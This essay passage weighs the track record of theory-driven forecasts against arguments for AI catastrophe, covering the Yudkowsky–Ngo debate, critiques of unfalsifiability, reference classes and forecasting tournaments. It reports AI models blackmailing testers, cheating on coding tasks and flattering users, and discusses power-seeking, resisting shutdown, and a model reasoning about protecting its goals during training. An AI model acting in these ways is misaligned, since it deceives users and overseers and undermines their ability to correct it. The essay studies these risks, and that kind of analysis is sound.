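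Whether a forecast succeeded also depends on how it was worded and what measure is used to judge it. Ehrlich's most famous claim was about the 1970s, but Cambridge University Press (2017) reports that later editions of his book changed this to the 1980s. According to Retro Report, he also forecast that 65 million Americans would starve. These can be counted as one failure or several. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) puts famine deaths in the 2010s at 1.1 million, while Ehrlich's own, much larger count includes hunger of every kind.

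Eight cases would be too few to establish a success rate even if they had been chosen at random. If three of eight randomly chosen forecasts came true, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 9% to 76%. The cases also aren't independent, since Ehrlich borrowed from Malthus, and Samuelson and Hagen shared much of their reasoning.

Patterns can also easily arise by chance. A feature unrelated to success will still match the results, or their reverse, in at least six of eight cases 29% of the time. If all six features in the table were unrelated to success, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would appear to separate successes from failures this well. Anyone who counts a forecast's assumptions also knows how it turned out, and may look harder for weak premises in the failures.

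A single outcome may also be partly luck. Roehner and colleagues simulated a population in which pairs of people who agree persuade their neighbours, until everyone holds the same opinion. In 10,000 runs with the same settings, the effects of a sudden shock varied widely. If a shock leaves opinion evenly divided, either side is equally likely to win. The researchers therefore advise caution in interpreting real events, since there are few historical examples and each happens only once.

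## Whether this record is the right comparison for arguments about advanced AI

Some of the most alarming forecasts about artificial intelligence are theory-driven in the same sense as Marx's and Ehrlich's. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means AI far more capable than people. Their argument rests on general claims about how such a system would behave.

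One claim is that capable AI systems will pursue goals coherently, choosing actions for the results they expect. Another is that these systems will seek power, because money, computers and not being switched off help with almost any goal. The last is that it will be hard to align these systems with the goals developers intend, because training rewards behaviour, and a system could behave well during training for many different reasons. If all three claims hold and such systems become stronger than humanity, people could lose control permanently.

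People can reasonably be confident of claims about advanced AI before the evidence arrives if those claims resemble laws of physics, but they should be much less sure if the claims resemble the theories behind the forecasts of famine and revolution.

### Ngo asks for a successful prediction

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued about this with Yudkowsky in writing in 2021. Ngo took the danger seriously but did not share Yudkowsky's confidence. He began with a forecast Yudkowsky had defended in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, gets better at improving it, and soon becomes far more capable. Over the next decade, most progress came instead from training neural networks with much more data and computing power.

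Ngo thought Yudkowsky had relied too much on a neat abstraction. Yudkowsky said his argument was correct but about the wrong subject. He had focused on the most interesting way Hanson's case for slow progress could fail and overlooked the duller possibility that adding computing power would simply work. He compared this to a company that worries about serving a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app.

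Ngo replied that a forecast must also assume that nothing else will make the argument irrelevant first. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he had learned to state that assumption openly. Ngo added that another surprise of this size could make the argument about coherent goals less relevant too. Yudkowsky thought another surprise was quite possible, but objected to expecting one that happened to make AI safe. He put the chance that such a "miracle" would save humanity below 10%, largely because he thought people were unprepared to take advantage of one.

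They then turned to expected utility theory, the mathematics behind the claim about coherent goals. An agent that follows the theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. An agent whose preferences don't fit the theory can lose money for nothing. If it will pay £1 to swap C for B, £1 to swap B for A, and £1 to swap A for C, it can end up with C again and be £3 poorer. Yudkowsky predicted that an AI trained until it can solve many new kinds of problem will weigh outcomes roughly as the theory describes.

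Ngo asked which successful predictions the theory had already made. Yudkowsky answered that its predictions look trivial because common sense already makes them. For example, it predicts that people will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money. Ngo objected that any theory can fit facts that people already know. Clever people have often overrated how well an elegant theory fits the evidence, and he thought advance predictions were about the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky said there were only two examples of general problem-solving to learn from, natural selection and humans. He argued that people who refuse to reason from them will rely on some unstated theory instead.

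In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky said Ngo was confusing mathematical ideas with empirical theories. The discovery of Neptune was evidence for Newton's law of gravity because the law could have been wrong about the planets, but no such discovery would test calculus. Yudkowsky considered expected utility closer to arithmetic than to a new law of gravity, so he thought Ngo should have asked how anyone knows that AI will resemble the abstraction.

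Ngo said he first needed to know whether the idea was precise enough to imply anything. To him, Yudkowsky's claims sounded like the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which holds that investors' beliefs about markets change those markets. Successful predictions would help him tell a precise concept from a suggestive metaphor.

The fund forecast suggests a way to settle part of this dispute. Sharpe's arithmetic is certain, but whether professional managers trail the index also depends on how closely they resemble the market as a whole. The result about the three trades is equally certain, but we can't infer from it which systems will have lasting goals or what those goals will be. Some critics add that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that values only twitching. Yudkowsky was therefore right that nobody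 needs to test the mathematics, but Ngo was also right to ask for evidence that it describes real AI systems.

One participant in the discussion proposed a test in biology. Bacteria can often turn one nutrient into another and back. If they use resources efficiently, biologists should be able to assign each substance a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction that reduces total value. A clear exception with no hidden benefit to the cell would count heavily against the theory. If the prediction held, it would be evidence about evolved organisms, and only indirectly about neural networks.

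Yudkowsky didn't claim that his argument was as certain as physics. He said that if the subject were thermodynamics, he would call the opposing idea a perpetual motion machine and the debate would end.

### Marxism and multiplied probabilities

A commenter on an online forum made the case for comparing these arguments with social theory. An intellectual Marxist in the early twentieth century had a complex, consistent theory that decades of debate had refined, with standard answers to the usual objections. The commenter thought such theorists go wrong by forgetting to multiply probabilities. If W, X and Y each have a 70% chance of being true, and Z has an 80% chance if they all are, then the argument gives Z a probability of:

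0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 27%

The AI argument also has several premises, including that AI systems seek power, that a superintelligent one could quickly overpower humanity, and that a better understanding of AI won't provide an easy solution.

The calculation assumes the premises are independent, but they probably aren't. If AI is very good at long-range planning, for example, both power-seeking and a rapid takeover become more likely. Suppose W has a 70% chance, and X and Y each have a 90% chance if the earlier premises are true. The result is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 45%. Several routes may also lead to the same outcome. If there were two independent routes to disaster, each with a 27% chance, the chance of at least one would be 47%.

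A critic can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by dividing the argument for it into enough uncertain steps. The same method works against optimists, whose conclusion may depend on developers noticing each serious problem, finding a fix, and using it even when a competitor doesn't. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a good check on someone who treats a long argument as certain, but it doesn't give a trustworthy probability by itself.

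Another participant in the 2021 discussion objected to citing the poor record of other theories, which he considered a shortcut. He argued that critics who think the theory doesn't apply to AI should identify a relevant difference and show that it undermines the conclusion. That is a fair demand of anyone who calls the argument refuted. But Ehrlich's readers could reasonably have doubted his certainty before they knew which of his premises about farming was wrong.

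### The charge that the theory can't be tested

Marxists could attribute a fall in profits to Marx's law and a rise to the countervailing tendencies. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. Barnett and colleagues accept that nobody can yet show a hostile superintelligence, but they argue that a theory of how training shapes AI should predict something about existing systems. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour by today's chatbots is little evidence about the chatbots' real goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have an interest in the answer.

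The strength of this charge depends on what the theory's defenders would have expected to see. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance of being true, and thinks today's systems are 99% likely to behave well if it is false. Seeing them behave well lowers the theory's probability to 49% if good behaviour at this stage was 95% likely under the theory, and to 34% if it was 50% likely. Defenders who name that likelihood only after seeing the behaviour can always choose 95%, which leaves the theory almost as probable as before.

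Yudkowsky and Soares cite existing models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users excessively as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are typically human. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply, the forum commenter S.K. cites stranger behaviour, such as one chatbot's obsession with spirals. S.K. also argues that today's models can't take over the world, so they would gain nothing by trying. Neither side had said beforehand which behaviour would count as human and which as alien, so these examples can't do much to settle the disagreement. Even a superintelligence with ordinary human ambitions could be dangerous.

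Barnett and colleagues also rely on a theory. They argue that evolution could shape human motives only through genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network, much as learning adjusts a brain. They therefore expect AI to acquire roughly the values it is trained on, just as people raised to think that lending at interest is immoral usually come to think so. S.K. replies that societies have condemned extramarital sex for centuries without preventing it. The argument from training is plausible, but it is as untested as Yudkowsky's on systems much more capable than their trainers.

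### Choosing the past cases

The track record of social theories is only one possible reference class. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected several others and calculated what each would imply about human extinction over fifty years. The table gives some of his weighted averages.

| Past cases | What he measured | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species it drove to extinction | 6.7% | 0–67% |
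| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0–59% |
| AI systems up to 2023 | Chance of killing everyone | 0.07% | 0–0.1% |
| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0–0.06% |

Combining such classes in different ways gave him anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction caused by AI by 2070. Even a single class can give very different answers. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the figure for inventions depends on a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened:

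(disasters + 0.5) ÷ (inventions + 1)

With seven harmless inventions the formula gives 6%, and with eighty it gives 0.6%. Critics call arguments over such choices "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing a class that supports its view. Freitas-Groff answers that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach their conclusion. People who expect disaster, for example, usually have to give great weight to what humans did to other animals.

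These are classes of events, whereas the comparison with Marx and Ehrlich is about a class of arguments. We may learn from an argument's type how confident its author should be without learning how dangerous AI is.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had re-examined the machine-learning models of civil war, doubt that any reference class fits. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they say a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases or a reliable theory. Astronomers have both for asteroid impacts, because they have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how often large ones should occur. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasters have neither for extinction caused by AI, and that any figure is therefore a guess.

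They also doubt that a good record on other questions can show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who are both perfect, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that if the two forecast different events, each would need about a trillion forecasts before Brier scores reliably revealed the difference. If both forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough, still far more than anyone makes.

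Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing against writing a particular figure for the risk into policy. But a government that decides to do nothing is also relying on a judgement of the risk. They accept that past breakthroughs and catastrophes can offer qualitative lessons. The record of theory-driven forecasts can offer such lessons too.

### Who has been right about AI so far

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The two groups argued for months and hardly changed each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 shorter-range questions that the organisers could score by mid-2025. The table gives the probability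 each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so more severely. Both groups also overestimated green technology. They expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did, so the forecasters weren't cautious about every technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat rules that assumed no change or extended the trend.

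The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on long-term risks, so the specialists' higher estimate of extinction is not necessarily the better one. The four AI results are evidence about how fast AI improves, and superforecasters who were wrong about that could still be right that people will keep control of it.

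The same distinction applies to *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026), in which the former journalist Dylan Matthews regrets having dismissed worries about AI in 2015 as speculation about a technology that didn't exist. He now thinks that reasoning from first principles worked "shockingly well in this case". He praises Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford for accurate forecasts of AI in 2025, though both greatly underestimated the companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews expected the actual figure to be $650 to 700 billion. These forecasters saw how important AI would become when most institutions didn't. But the forecasts he scores are about progress and money, and extending trends could have produced several of them. Matthews also works for a foundation that funds research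 on AI risk.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected less flattering examples in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). By Garfinkel's account, Yudkowsky thought in 1999 that dangerous nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI more capable than humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the 2008 debate he imagined a few programmers with "a brain in a box in a basement" and gave little role to the huge amounts of computing power that AI now uses. By 2022 he was writing as if extinction was virtually certain.

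Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked unfavourable examples and that a full survey would look better. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the 1999 forecast, which he described as only a guess, and he disowns what he wrote up to 2001. He also recognised the importance of advanced AI long before most computer scientists did. His record is a reason both to examine his arguments and to discount his stated confidence.

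Sceptics also reason from theory, and their record is mixed too. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) assessed several well-known forecasts. The scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field, were far too optimistic, although they would have seemed the best judges at the time. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher outside the field who attacked their methods, was largely right about the difficulties they would meet. Another philosopher, John Lucas, argued from a theorem in logic that machines could never equal minds, but his argument put no limit on what machines could do.

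### A model that reasons about its own training

In October 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported behaviour that bears directly on the dispute. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions might affect future training, for example that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. The researchers hadn't prompted it to do this, and the tests didn't mention training.

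A pessimist can point out that theorists expected something similar. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a system with goals would try to stop anyone from changing them. A model that wanted to keep a bad goal could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. An optimist can reply that GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, which is roughly what training should achieve. Højmark and Newman mention both points, and their best guess is that the habit came from the model's efforts to earn rewards in training.

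The report fits Omohundro's theory better than the view that such reasoning is science fiction. But the behaviour appeared only occasionally, whereas Omohundro had described a general tendency. Armstrong and colleagues had already judged his predictions much better as a warning of what AI might do than as a statement of what it must do. To learn more from the next report of this kind, each side would have to say in advance how often it expects such reasoning to appear in more capable models, and which goals it expects the models to protect.

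### Taking the claims one at a time

The conclusion that everyone will die holds only if all the claims are true and people don't stop the work in time. The record of social theories is therefore a strong reason not to be nearly certain of it. Yudkowsky's warnings might also prompt precautions, and if no disaster followed, neither side could easily show that it had been right.

The forecast of rapid AI progress has been largely accurate, but that doesn't tell us whether forecasts of what AI will try to do are also accurate. Ehrlich correctly forecast population growth, but the mass famine he expected to result from it didn't happen.

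The claim about coherent goals combines mathematics with an assumption about real systems, as the fund forecast did. Companies want AI that can finish long tasks, and a system that keeps undoing its own work won't finish them. AI will therefore probably show some coherence in the kinds of work companies train it to do. Whether a system will pursue one goal for years in situations unlike its training is much less certain.

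Theorists predict power-seeking from an incentive, just as they predict Popper's black market. Almost any long-term goal creates that incentive. But as with the failed forecasts, the outcome also depends on opposing forces. Here these include training, monitoring, and other goals the system may have, such as obeying instructions. Nobody has measured how strong these forces will be in systems more capable than today's.

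The claim that alignment will remain too hard is partly a prediction about what engineers will fail to discover, and Malthus and Ehrlich got this kind of prediction wrong. Optimists who expect developers to fix every problem in time are also predicting discoveries. Like Friedman and Phelps, but unlike Malthus and Ehrlich, Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to expect the force opposing their predicted outcome to weaken. They argue that engineers can normally test a technology, watch it fail and improve it, but can't do this once a failure would kill everyone.

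Barnett and colleagues answer that AI will pass through many intermediate stages. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful to switch off easily but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems at that level to reveal problems while people can still correct them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has compared training to animal breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would probably be friendly at ordinary levels of ability, but that the method might fail at levels far beyond them. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the failures of intermediate systems will resemble those of later ones. Developers can gather evidence on this by checking whether fixes that worked on one generation of models still work on the next.
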